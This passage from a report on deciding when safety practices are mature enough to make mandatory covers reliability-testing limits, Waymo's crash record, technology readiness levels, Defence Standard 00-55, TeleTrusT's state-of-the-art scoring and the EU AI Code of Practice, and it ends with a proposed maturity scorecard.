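Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA by asking how long engineers would have to wait for a single failure. For a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, the expected wait is more than a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They thought that budgets would rarely cover more than ten copies.

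Fixing faults as they are found does not shorten the wait enough. Frequent faults show up first, so each later repair removes a rarer fault and improves the system less. Littlewood and Strigini examined one command and control program in which the total testing time by the 40th failure was 22 times the average time between failures at that point. By the 130th failure, the ratio was about 70. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once per 5,000 years of running.

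Some systems avoid the problem because engineers can test them much faster than they run in service. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program handles one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait in their example falls to 1.3 years. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so engineers can't speed up their tests this way.

Certifiers of airliner software accepted that nobody could demonstrate such a number and asked for good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that the requirement remains in place, but this method of certification cannot show whether the software meets it. The same objection applies to any committee considering an impressive failure rate for a standard, because if no feasible record could support the number, an assessor can only check paperwork.

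### Waymo's 271 million miles

Driverless cars are better suited to counting, because human drivers crash often enough to provide a comparison. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by that rate) to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

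That case requires the fewest miles, because it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. If the cars' death rate were 20% lower, showing it would take about 11 billion. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so 161 million miles would be enough to confirm a 20% reduction in them. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release.

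Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer crashes over the total distance.

Waymo did this analysis itself, and some of its choices favour it. It raises the human crash rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. It also weights the human rate towards the districts where its cars drive most, which gives rates from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Neither choice explains the reduction, which would still be about 74% without the correction for unreported crashes, and about 66% if all of Waymo's driving were compared with the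 low Phoenix rate. Waymo publishes its data for others to check, and its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, it found 81% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers, almost the same as Waymo's figure. For all crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police, the reduction was 68% overall but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo did 4% worse than people. It is therefore well established that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes, but the exact size of the reduction depends on which crashes researchers count and which drivers they use for comparison.

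Waymo's comparison groups deaths with serious injuries and reports 95% fewer crashes in that category. The published rates imply about three such crashes, against 58 expected from human drivers. Those numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion about deaths alone. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving a Waymo car, a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have had a 5% chance of the same result. A single death would raise the upper bound on the fleet's death rate to about 1.7 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate. The national rate also includes freeways, country roads and motorcycles, so it is a poor benchmark for a city taxi.

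Kalra and Paddock were right about testing before release. Waymo accumulated nearly all of these miles by carrying passengers after it opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Kalra's testimony to Congress, *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits* (2017), had suggested allowing a small number of unconventional vehicles on the road first and raising the limit once they had proved safe. This is a sensible way to build a record, but the public bears some of the risk while the record is still short.

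### A record covers the conditions that produced it

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Its cars kept running on city streets.

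The 271.3 million miles were little help in foreseeing this, because the comparison is for surface streets and leaves freeways out of the human figures. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) had already pointed out that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. None of its cities gets much snow either. Another hundred million miles in Phoenix would make the estimate for that city more precise but would not show how the cars behave in a blizzard. An engineer who rates a system at technology readiness level 9, meaning proven in real operation, should therefore specify the conditions in which it was proven.

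Codifying a practice can extend it to conditions that its operating record doesn't cover. The first firms to adopt an inspection method are often careful ones with experienced inspectors. Once the law requires the method, reluctant firms will use it too, and will hire inspectors who are new to it. A committee should look for results from ordinary firms before assuming that the early adopters' failure rate will apply more widely.

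### What spoils a record

Changing the system is the most common way to invalidate a record. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a mailing-list post in which Strigini points out that the RAND calculation assumes that neither the car nor its use changes. Waymo approves its software release by release, so its miles belong to a succession of versions. Pooling them gives a fair account of how the service has performed, but only indirect evidence about the latest version.

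A repair resets the record for the same reason. Suppose a program runs a million times without failing, then fails, and a programmer fixes the fault. If the new version has run 10,000 times without failing, that record supports a bound of 1 in 3,300. Some of the earlier evidence still counts if the fix was small, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to the damage a bad fix can do. Engineers have to run the new version for a long time to be confident that the fix did no damage. They can keep more of the old record if they isolate the safety function, for instance on a separate computer, because they can then show that most changes do not affect it. A standard that accepts operating experience as evidence should require firms to count each version's runs separately and to give a written reason whenever they add the counts together.

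Unreported failures make a record look better than it is. If users report only half of all failures, a record with no reports supports a bound of 6/n instead of 3/n, and if they report one in ten, 30/n. The same correction applies to incident reports from AI developers. Driverless cars' records can instead look worse than they are, because companies must report scrapes that an ordinary driver would ignore. IIHS judged that only 22% of the 736 crashes it examined were serious enough for a person to report. It also found that, apart from Waymo, the companies did not disclose how many driverless miles they had driven, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

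A safety device may also have had few real chances to fail. Days without low water added to the service time of the Grover boiler's fusible plug but did not test it. The committee should therefore count demands, the occasions on which the device had to work. If a valve has been in place for 10,000 days and the pressure rose too high on three of them, it has had three trials. If it worked all three times, its failure rate could still be as high as 63% (the 95% upper confidence bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/3)).

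Finally, the trials may not be independent. If a tester runs a program a million times by feeding it the same 1,000 inputs 1,000 times each, the program may repeat the same 1,000 answers. The effective number of trials is then closer to 1,000, and the bound rises from three in a million to three in a thousand. Ageing breaks the assumption in a different way. A crack grows with every heating and cooling, so a boiler's fifteenth year is more dangerous than its first, and fourteen years without a failure are a poor guide to it.

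### When engineers can claim more than the count supports

Engineers reply that they almost never rely on a count alone. Nobody waited for three billion hours of flight before trusting a new airliner. Engineers also have near misses, data on components, and experience with similar designs, and it would be foolish to ignore this evidence.

Near misses are useful because they are more common than accidents. Waymo says that the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so a crash count would have missed them, but they gave California enough reason to act. Using near misses to estimate an accident rate is harder, because it requires knowing how often a near miss becomes an accident. Estimating deaths from Waymo's injury record requires a similar ratio. In Kalra and Paddock's figures for human drivers, there was about one death for every 70 reported injuries. If the same ratio held for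 driverless crashes, deaths would have fallen by about the same percentage as injuries, and the drop in serious injuries suggests that deaths probably have fallen. But software may make rare mistakes that no human driver would make, and those could be unusually deadly, so nobody can put a number on the death rate of driverless cars until the ratio has been measured in their own crashes.

Component data can support very strong claims if the components fail independently. Butler and Finelli give the example of three programs that vote on every output and are each wrong once in a million runs. If their errors are independent, two of them will be wrong together about three times in a trillion. This reasoning works for electronic hardware when engineers give each unit its own power supply and shield it from the others. Knight and Leveson found that it does not work for software. They had 27 versions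 of one program written and ran each on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason is that some inputs are difficult for everybody, so programmers working separately make mistakes in the same places.

Testing cannot easily confirm the assumption either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours. Engineers could test for 100 years and would probably never see a joint failure. They might then claim that their system is hundreds of times safer than it is.

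Statisticians can use Bayes' theorem to combine the operating record with prior evidence, such as experience with earlier designs. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts with no opinion should, after t hours of failure-free running, give even odds that the system will run for another t hours without failure. An observer who expects a million failure-free hours after a thousand hours of testing must have more or less believed that from the start. A good development method offers less support than its sellers suggest. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all ten of its previous uses, the chance that it will do so again is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%, which leaves a one in twelve chance of a system that isn't reliable enough. This calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones.

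Prior evidence is much stronger for a boiler than for a program. If a plate holds at well above its working pressure, physics gives good reason to expect it to hold at lower pressures too. Software has no such margin, because it fails on particular combinations of inputs and not under a general stress that a tester can increase. Most of a proven boiler's record can therefore apply to a new boiler that differs only in a slightly thicker plate, whereas most of a program's record may not apply after a few lines are changed.

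Engineers can legitimately use the extra evidence if they have measured the link they rely on and can say what would prove it wrong. They should also write down their prior beliefs before they see the results. They should not use a developer's confidence to fill the gap between a thousand hours of testing and a claim about a billion hours.

The gap varies between systems. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), written from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case. Because they cannot do so in every case, Ashmore does not expect standards to require it, and he warns that a firm that only follows the standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Looking back after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*,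 explained that the limit on what anyone could demonstrate depends on the system, since a few lines of code in a reactor's shutdown system are much easier to assess than air traffic control. They complained that readers had wrongly credited them with a fixed limit. Cheap computers had also made very long simulated tests possible, although engineers must then check that the simulator is accurate and would detect a failure.

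A rule-maker can also avoid relying on failure rates too low to verify by testing. British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good they thought it was. If a plant needed more protection than that, its designers had to add a separate safety mechanism. A test team can run the 30,000 realistic demands needed to support a claim of one failure in 10,000.

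## Using technology readiness levels

An operating record takes years to build, and many practices that committees consider have only just begun to build one. Technology readiness levels grade how far a technology has come from a first idea towards routine use. According to NASA, its researcher Stan Sadin conceived the scale in 1974 with seven levels. The agency adopted the present nine in the 1990s. The levels suit spacecraft parts better than inspection methods or ways of writing software, so a committee has to adapt them before using them to grade a safety practice.

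### The nine levels

NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* gives a definition of each level and the evidence that engineers need to claim it. In simplified form:

| Level | What engineers have done | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observed and reported the basic principles | Peer-reviewed publication of the research |
| 2 | Worked out a concept or application, still speculative | A written description covering feasibility and benefit |
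| 3 | Shown by analysis and experiment that the critical function can work | Results that confirm predictions of the key parameters |
| 4 | Tested a rough version (a "breadboard") in the laboratory | Test results that agree with predictions, and a definition of the relevant environment |
| 5 | Tested a better version in the relevant environment | Test results, and a definition of what scaling up requires |
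| 6 | Demonstrated a prototype in the relevant environment | Test results that agree with predictions |
| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype in the actual operational environment | Test results that agree with predictions |
| 8 | Finished the system and qualified it for its intended use | Test results that verify the predictions |
| 9 | Operated the finished system successfully on a real mission | Documented results of the mission |

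The international version is ISO 16290, *Space systems* (2013), which ISO confirmed in 2024. It defines the relevant environment as the smallest part of the operating conditions needed to demonstrate the critical functions. For a satellite part, that might mean vacuum and cold but not the launch. The terms "relevant environment" and "operational environment" are easy to confuse. NASA's heading for level 6 refers to an operational environment, but the hardware description beside it refers to a relevant one.

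The two versions also differ at level 7. NASA asks for a demonstration in the actual operational environment. ISO 16290, as summarized in ECSS's *Adoption Notice of ISO 16290* (2014), allows engineers to test a fully representative model on the ground, with adequate margins. The same part could therefore be at level 7 under ISO 16290 and level 6 under NASA's scale. ECSS, which writes standards for Europe's space agencies and industry, also requires the part to pass a formal qualification review before anyone can claim level 7.

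### How an assessment works

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, describes a five-step procedure in its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020). A programme's managers write a plan and recruit a team. The team identifies the critical technologies, grades them, and writes a report for the managers to act on.

A technology is critical if the system needs it to meet its requirements and it is either new or used in a new way. A poor list of critical technologies undermines the rest of the assessment. In 2015 the US Navy left several technologies off its list for the Columbia-class submarine, and GAO concluded that the assessment understated the technical risk. Familiar technologies are easy to overlook. The Army missed some critical technologies in its Crusader artillery system partly because it had worked with some of them for so long.

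GAO recommends three to five assessors from outside the programme. They agree with the manager beforehand on what evidence will count. They then check what the engineers tested and under what conditions, and interview the people who ran the tests. They can decline to give a grade if the results are inconclusive. If the manager and the assessors disagree, the report should present both views with the evidence for each. GAO's experts think a grade stays valid for only one to six months, depending on how fast the technology changes.

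A group of technologies is rated at the level of its least mature member. Suppose a spacecraft has four critical parts at levels 9, 9, 9 and 3. The average is 7.5, but the spacecraft cannot fly because one part it needs exists only as a laboratory experiment.

GAO has some evidence that low readiness levels predict cost overruns and delays. The Comanche helicopter programme began with critical technologies at levels 3 and 5, and its costs and schedule both more than doubled. An anti-armour munition that started at levels 2 and 3 went 88% over budget. A satellite that started at level 6 and a Jaguar car that started at level 8 had no overruns or delays. Four products are a small sample, and GAO acknowledges that the Comanche had other problems. The comparison also doesn't cover accidents.

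### Grading a practice instead of a device

ISO 16290 is written for grading physical parts, but its definition of technology includes "methods of organization". GAO lets assessors treat a process as a critical technology, and a European handbook, ECSS (2017), applies the levels to software and manufacturing processes.

The operational environment of a safety practice is the organisations, staff and systems that will have to apply it. The practice has to withstand deadlines, staff turnover and managers with other priorities, much as space hardware has to withstand vacuum and vibration. The prototype is a written procedure and any training and tools it needs.

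The first three levels hardly change. At level 4 the inventors make the practice work on a small example, and at level 5 on a realistic one. Level 6 is harder, because people who did not invent the practice have to follow the written procedure on a full-scale problem. At level 7 one organisation uses it on a live project. At level 8 the procedure, training and tools are complete and somebody has tested them together, and at level 9 ordinary organisations use the practice routinely.

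Suppose a Massachusetts committee in 1904 wanted to require regular inspection of every boiler in the state. It could have graded the practice as follows.

1. Describe the practice and where it will apply. A qualified inspector examines each boiler inside and out at fixed intervals, on farms as well as in factories.
2. List the critical elements: the examination itself, the supply of inspectors, the owner's preparation (the boiler must be cold and empty) and the reports.
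3. Gather the evidence. Insurers had inspected factory boilers for decades, so all four elements are at level 9 in insured factories.
4. Check whether the evidence covers the new setting. The examination is the same on a farm, but the committee has no trial showing that inspectors can reach thousands of portable boilers or that farmers will prepare them. It gives those two elements a 5.
5. Take the lowest grade. Inspection is at level 9 for insured factories and level 5 for the whole state. A successful trial in one rural county would raise the statewide grade to 7.

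The fourth step follows ISO 16290. Under that standard, a part can lose its readiness level when engineers move it to a different system, unless they show that the new conditions are no more demanding.

### A mandate ahead of its time: Defence Standard 00-55

In 1991 the UK Ministry of Defence made a software safety practice compulsory before anyone had carried out all of it. Interim Defence Standard 00-55, whose requirements are in *Procurement of Safety Critical Software in Defence Equipment Part 1* (1991), covered all safety-critical software in defence equipment. It required developers to use formal methods, which meant specifying in mathematical notation what a program must do and then proving that the code did it. It also required independent verification and static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it.

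A defence minister told Parliament in April 1989 that no adequate standard for such software existed (Hansard, 1989). He left a consultation to decide how far formal methods would be mandatory. The draft came out that year and caused a controversy, which Tierney (1991), in *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56*, describes as an intensification of an existing British debate about formal methods.

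Some elements of the practice were well advanced by 1991. The evidence in the table comes mostly from *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (Jones and Thomas, 2020). Jones and Thomas both took part in much of this history. The grades are rough and benefit from hindsight.

| Element | Evidence by 1991 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying software in formal notation | IBM and Oxford University had applied the notation Z to CICS, a commercial product of more than half a million lines. The telecoms firm STC had trained over 200 engineers in another notation, VDM | 9 at IBM, about 6 for defence contractors |
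| Static analysis | Two sets of tools were on the market, and analysts were using one on the protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor | 7 |
| Proving that code meets its specification | Researchers had informally defined SPARK, a version of the Ada language suited to proof, in 1987. Its formal definition came only in 1994 | 5 |
| All the requirements together | No system had attempted them | 2 or 3 |

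The first system to attempt them all was SHOLIS, a shipboard computer that advises the crew on whether helicopters can operate safely. The software firm Praxis built it in 1996 and 1997, five years after the standard appeared. Chapman reports in *Industrial Experience with SPARK* that about eight engineers sharing one server proved some 9,000 logical conditions about the code, the largest such effort the firm knew of.

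Critics had said that proof required a doctorate in mathematics and lacked effective tools. Chapman reports that SHOLIS refuted both objections and that proof found faults more cheaply than testing did. He worked for Praxis, which sold the SPARK tools and had unusually experienced staff. SHOLIS is therefore good evidence for level 7 when experts do the work, but it does not show that an ordinary contractor could do the same.

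Others doubted that the field was settled enough. Barroca and McDermid, in *Formal Methods*, noted that the first safety-critical applications were only starting and that no standard approach offered a complete solution. Ould (1991), in *Testing*, compared the standard's testing requirements with what was then possible and challenged toolmakers to improve matters.

Two other projects supported the concerns about scale. The nuclear regulator required formal verification of the Sizewell B software, about 100,000 lines that the American company Westinghouse had written without a formal specification. The analysis took from 1989 to 1993, cost £7 million and involved more than 80 people at its peak. A review attributed much of the cost to translating the specifications into mathematics by hand. Chapman describes another project that tried to convert its code to SPARK after testing it. The work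 slowed badly, and the finished system did not meet its requirements. Both projects added the mathematics after the code was written, which a team new to formal methods is especially likely to do.

Skills were a problem too. Praxis found that computer science graduates could start reading a formal specification after five days of teaching, but learning to write a good one took longer and required experienced colleagues. These skills are also easy to lose. IBM and Oxford won a Queen's Award for the CICS work in 1992, but when some of the participants met again in 2011, they found little trace of Z at the IBM laboratory. Supporters had moved to other jobs and less sympathetic managers had taken over. ISO 16290 lets a technology drop to a lower level when an organisation with unique skills closes. But a practice can decline even if the organisation survives, because it depends so heavily on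 the people who know it.

The critics were therefore wrong that working engineers could not do proofs, but right that the defence industry as a whole was not ready for the full set of requirements. Without the standard, the SHOLIS team might never have attempted to meet them, and the project led to improvements in the tools. But the ministry could have got much of that benefit from a trial, like those it ran for 00-56, the companion standard on hazard analysis. *Safety Management* (1991) reports that live projects tried the first draft of 00-56 while it was out for comment in 1989, and that the lessons helped to shape the second draft.

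In August 1997, a new edition replaced the interim standard and its guidance volume, *The Procurement of Safety Critical Software in Defence Equipment* (1991). It covered safety-related software more widely and let projects adjust their methods to how much safety depended on the software, but still called for formal methods in the most critical cases. In 2004 the ministry moved the subject into a new edition of 00-56, which set safety goals and left contractors to choose their methods and justify them in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence.

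### Problems with the scale

The levels are ordinal, so they rank technologies but do not measure the distance between them. A practice at level 6 is not twice as ready as one at level 3. ISO 16290 warns that the effort needed to move from one level to the next varies widely and that the scale does not indicate how much is needed. Moving from level 3 to 4 may take a month, while moving from 6 to 7 may take ten years.

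The levels also grade each part of a practice separately, but parts that work well alone can conflict. For example, one rule might require a firm to install security fixes within 14 days while another requires it to test every change for a month. The whole practice is therefore at most as ready as its weakest part. In 2006, researchers at the Stevens Institute of Technology proposed a system readiness level that also grades how well the parts fit together. This helps fill the gap, but it does arithmetic on grades that only indicate rank order, so the result can look precise but mean little. A trial of the whole practice is more informative than a combined score.

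Optimism about readiness is harder to correct, and GAO found it throughout government acquisition, particularly among contractors seeking contracts and managers seeking funding. One weather satellite programme began with only one of its 14 critical technologies mature, and further testing showed that another was less mature than its backers had thought. Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar (2015), in *Technology Readiness Levels at 40*, interviewed people who use the scale and also heard complaints that the grades were subjective. Some agencies use standard questionnaires to make grading more consistent, though GAO's experts disagree about whether these help or just encourage box-ticking. A better check for a safety practice is to give the written procedure to a firm that had no part in developing it and see how far its staff get without help.

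### A version for machine learning

A machine-learning system can get worse even if its code stays the same, because its behaviour depends on data that change. Lavin and colleagues (2022), in *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems*, adapted the scale to deal with this. Their version runs from level 0 (first principles) to level 9 (deployment). The early levels cover research, and at level 5 a model becomes a capability that a product team can use. Level 7 covers integration, and once the system is deployed, engineers monitor it for changes in its data and performance.

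A review panel decides whether a project may move up a level. It can also send a project back to an earlier level, which Lavin and colleagues treat as a normal part of development. Each project has a short document, called a card, that records its current level, its data, its known weaknesses and any ethical concerns. These features would help with safety practices too, since the next user could learn from a card which conditions were untested. But the framework grades machine-learning systems, and the methods a developer uses to test or control a model need separate grades, because a high grade for the model does not carry over to them.

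### Ready but ineffective

A practice can reach level 9 without anyone having measured whether it prevents harm. NASA compares a technology's performance with predictions, and those predictions may concern only whether people can carry out the procedure. ISO 16290 warns against confusing the "critical functions" it grades with safety-critical ones. Level 9 is also weak evidence of reliability, because one successful mission can be enough to reach it.

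Passwords with mixed characters were at level 9 in thousands of organisations, even though attackers kept guessing them. The evidence for formal methods is better but still incomplete. Two academics analysed the code and records of an air traffic information system that Praxis had built with formal methods. They concluded, with many reservations, that such methods can contribute to very reliable code.

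A low grade is therefore more decisive than a high one. Firms cannot yet carry out a practice at level 3, so a rule requiring it will protect nobody. They can carry out a practice at level 9, but the committee still needs separate evidence that doing so makes anything safer. Boiler inspection was at level 9 in the insured factories of Massachusetts when an inspector passed the Grover boiler as sound, and the boiler later exploded.

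## Combining the tests into a verdict

A practice can do well on one test and badly on another, as mixed-character passwords and the proofs in Defence Standard 00-55 did. A committee needs a fixed way to combine such results into a verdict, or its members will give the most weight to whichever result suits them.

### TeleTrusT's score

The German IT security association TeleTrusT has published such a method. German and European laws require firms to consider the state of the art in IT security but do not define it, so TeleTrusT set up a task force in 2015 to work out what the term includes. The resulting guide is not legally binding, but Clyde & Co's *Recalibrating IT security* (2025) reports that auditors, buyers and supervisory authorities often refer to it. The latest edition came out in June 2025.

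In the method TeleTrusT (2023) describes, experts answer guiding questions about how far specialists recognise a measure and how well proven it is in practice. Each question has three possible answers, corresponding to the three levels in the Kalkar decision, and the experts must justify their choice. Each answer earns points, and the averages for recognition and proof in practice give the measure's position on a chart. Measures not yet on the market lie on the left. Once they reach the market, they count as state of the art, and as they become standardised, they move to the top right, where the acknowledged rules are. If experts stop trusting a measure, it drops to the bottom and firms should give it up.

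Multi-factor authentication can illustrate the scoring. It requires users to prove who they are with at least two different kinds of evidence, such as a password, a device they carry or a fingerprint. Suppose each dimension has three questions, answers score from 1 (research) to 3 (acknowledged rule), and a measure must average at least 2.5 on each dimension to count as an acknowledged rule. These questions and points are invented to show the arithmetic.

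| Dimension | Question | Points | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Do leading experts recommend it? | 3 | |
| | Do published standards include it? | 3 | |
| | Do experts agree on how to do it? | 2 | 2.67 |
| Proof in practice | How long has it been on the market? | 3 | |
| | How widely do firms use it? | 2 | |
| | How well has it withstood attacks? | 2 | 2.33 |

Multi-factor authentication falls just short on proof in practice, so it is state of the art. UNINET, a consultancy that takes part in the task force, classifies it the same way in its *TeleTrusT Handreichung Stand der Technik zur Umsetzung zukunftsfähiger Sicherheitskonzepte* (2025).

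The method has three strengths. Experts rate each measure anonymously before a panel discusses it, which makes it harder for one confident member to sway the rest. The written reasons let later readers see why a measure got its grade. TeleTrusT also aims to publish a new edition every two years.

### What the score leaves out

The most serious gap is that the score does not measure effectiveness. TeleTrusT (2018) assumes that a measure suits its purpose, because the guide assesses kinds of technology and not particular products. The 2023 edition makes the same assumption. Mixed-character password rules would have scored well on both dimensions in 2010. The guide lists further conditions for choosing a product, including successful use in practice, but they do not affect the score.

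Averaging can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose another measure has the same marks for recognition as multi-factor authentication, has been on the market for years (3 points) and is in use almost everywhere (3), but attackers now get past it easily (1). Its average for proof in practice is also 2.33, so the two measures land on the same point of the chart. Experts may eventually lower its marks for recognition, but until then the chart hides the weakness, which is what a buyer most needs to know about.

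TeleTrusT also defines the state of the art as the best performance available on the market, so a measure can leave the research level when somebody starts selling it. The Immission Control Act is stricter and requires that a measure's practical suitability appear assured. A market test also favours sellers. The guide covers software for detecting attacks on computers, and two employees of CrowdStrike, which sells such software, contributed to the 2023 edition. UNINET's slides class this software as state of the art. That may well be right, but a committee should want evidence from people who do not sell it.

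### "State of the art" in the EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI relies on a similar phrase and gives even less guidance on how to apply it. AI companies can voluntarily use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the Code, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It also lists xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter is for the few companies with the most advanced models.

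The glossary reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) distinguishes best practice from the state of the art. Best practice is what providers of these models accept at the time as the best way to assess and reduce severe risks. The Code defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". A provider may also choose an even more innovative approach, and must be able to justify its choice to the AI Office, the European Commission's department for enforcing these rules. According to a recital in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, providers will often need at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

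Best practice in the Code most resembles Germany's acknowledged rules, since both depend on acceptance. But German courts look for agreement across a whole trade and proof in practice. The Code requires only acceptance by providers, and its drafters assumed the chapter would apply to 5 to 15 of them. A few companies could therefore make a weak practice count as best practice by agreeing on it.

The Code's state of the art is harder to place. Like the German state of the art, it does not depend on general acceptance. But its definition includes the forefront of research and does not require anyone to show that a measure works in practice, which brings it closer to the state of science and technology. Under the Code, a provider could argue that a good research paper is enough to make a filter state of the art, while a German official would want successful trials first.

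The Commission used yet another definition of the state of the art when it asked standards bodies to write standards for the AI Act. Under that definition, quoted in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), the state of the art rests on consolidated findings that people accept as good practice and need not include research that is still experimental. The same practice could therefore be too experimental for a standard under the AI Act and still be state of the art under the Code. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) calls the Commission's definition vague to the point of circularity, because it is unclear whether standards should follow the state of the art or determine it.

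Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, try to make the Code's phrase usable. They argue that providers alone should not decide what is state of the art, and that scholars, civil society and independent experts should have a part in it too. A measure would have to meet three criteria:

- **Availability.** Providers can actually adopt it.
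- **Proportionality.** It strikes the best balance between effectiveness and burden, with more burden acceptable where the risk is high or uncertain.
- **Verifiability.** Independent people can check the claims made for it and, where there are tests, reproduce the results.

Anyone could submit evidence for a new measure. The AI Office would assess it, with help from the AI Act's Scientific Panel where necessary. A European Commission call for applications (2025) requires panel members to be independent of AI providers. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a summary by The Future Society, one of the institutes behind the memo, also proposes a public register of measures that currently qualify, with restricted access to sensitive details.

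The availability criterion would bring the Code's phrase back towards the German state of the art, because a measure that nobody can build yet would not qualify. Verifiability partly fills the gap in TeleTrusT's method. Proportionality is the weak point, since nobody can weigh effectiveness against burden without first measuring effectiveness, and The Future Society leaves it to the AI Office to specify how. The Future Society would also accept expert opinion, peer review or independent reproduction as validation of a claim, but the history of bite-mark evidence is a good reason to treat expert opinion as the weakest of these. The memo comes partly from research and civil-society groups that would gain influence under its proposals, but its objection to letting providers judge themselves is sound.

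A register can work. Cryptographers already have one in the EU's list of agreed cryptographic mechanisms, which sets out the methods that all the national certification authorities accept. PQShield's *ENISA publishes draft of Agreed Cryptographic Mechanisms version 3* reports that a third version is in draft, following the second version of May 2025. Officials can revise the list without changing any law. Cryptographers have the advantage of a common unit, bits of strength, for comparing most entries.

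### A maturity scorecard

The scorecard below is this report's own way of combining the five tests. No standards body has adopted it, and nobody has checked its verdicts against a large sample of past decisions. Assessors mark the practice as a pass, partial or fail on each test, without assigning points, and write down the reason.

| Test | Pass | Partial | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioner consensus | Competent people with different interests accept the specific requirement, and no reasoned objection remains unanswered | They agree on the aim but not on the method or the figures | A serious technical objection remains unanswered, or only the practice's supporters gave their views |
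| Validated measure | Assessors agree on who complies, and the measure predicts harm where the rule will apply | Assessors agree and can spot known defects, but there are no outcome data | Assessors disagree, or firms can raise the score without becoming safer |
| Stable threat | Each assumption will probably last until the first review, or would fail gradually enough for users to adjust | An assumption may well fail sooner, but users have a second line of protection | An assumption may well fail suddenly and leave users exposed, or nobody can state the assumptions |
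| Operational track record | There have been enough real demands, in the conditions the rule will cover, to support the claimed failure rate | The record is good but short, or comes from unusually careful firms | There have been no real demands, or the practice has often failed |
| Technology readiness | Level 8 or 9 in ordinary firms | Level 6 or 7 | Level 5 or below |

Missing evidence counts as a fail. Otherwise a practice's sponsors would do better by not looking.

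How many passes a practice needs depends on what the committee wants to write.

| Test | Result duty | Process rule | Technical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioner consensus | Partial | **Pass** | **Pass** |
| Validated measure | **Pass** | Partial | **Pass** |
| Stable threat | Partial | Partial | **Pass** |
| Operational track record | Not needed | Partial | **Pass** |
| Technology readiness | Not needed | **Pass** | **Pass** |

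The measure is essential for a result duty. The steamboat compensation laws failed to reduce explosions because nobody could tell beforehand whether a boiler was safe. Practitioners have to agree on the goal and know roughly what the danger is, but they can disagree about the remedy, since each firm chooses its own. If no firm has a method that achieves the result, the duty amounts to a ban. A legislature may want a ban, as the German parliament did for nuclear plants without the necessary precautions, but it should choose it openly.

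Readiness and consensus are indispensable for a process rule because it depends on people. Ordinary firms must be able to carry it out and must understand it in the same way. An auditor must also be able to tell a real inspection from a sham one. The threat can be less stable, because a competent inspector may notice a kind of crack that the rule's writers had never seen. Record-keeping rules can again be codified without evidence that they prevent harm.

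A technical method needs all five passes because it fixes the engineering for everybody, so every firm repeats the committee's mistakes.

### Why the lowest grade should decide

Under this scheme, a practice must reach the required grade on every test, so a high grade on one cannot make up for a shortfall on another. Engineers use the technology readiness scale in the same way when they rate a system by its least mature part.

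Averages would be unreliable even if every grade were correct. Pass, partial and fail are only a ranking, so the number of points for each is arbitrary, and the committee could pick the winner by choosing the points. For example, one practice might get a pass and a fail, and another two partials. If a fail is worth 0, a partial 1 and a pass 2, they tie. If a pass is worth 3 instead, the first practice wins by 3 points to 2. If a partial is then raised to 2, the second wins by 4 to 3.

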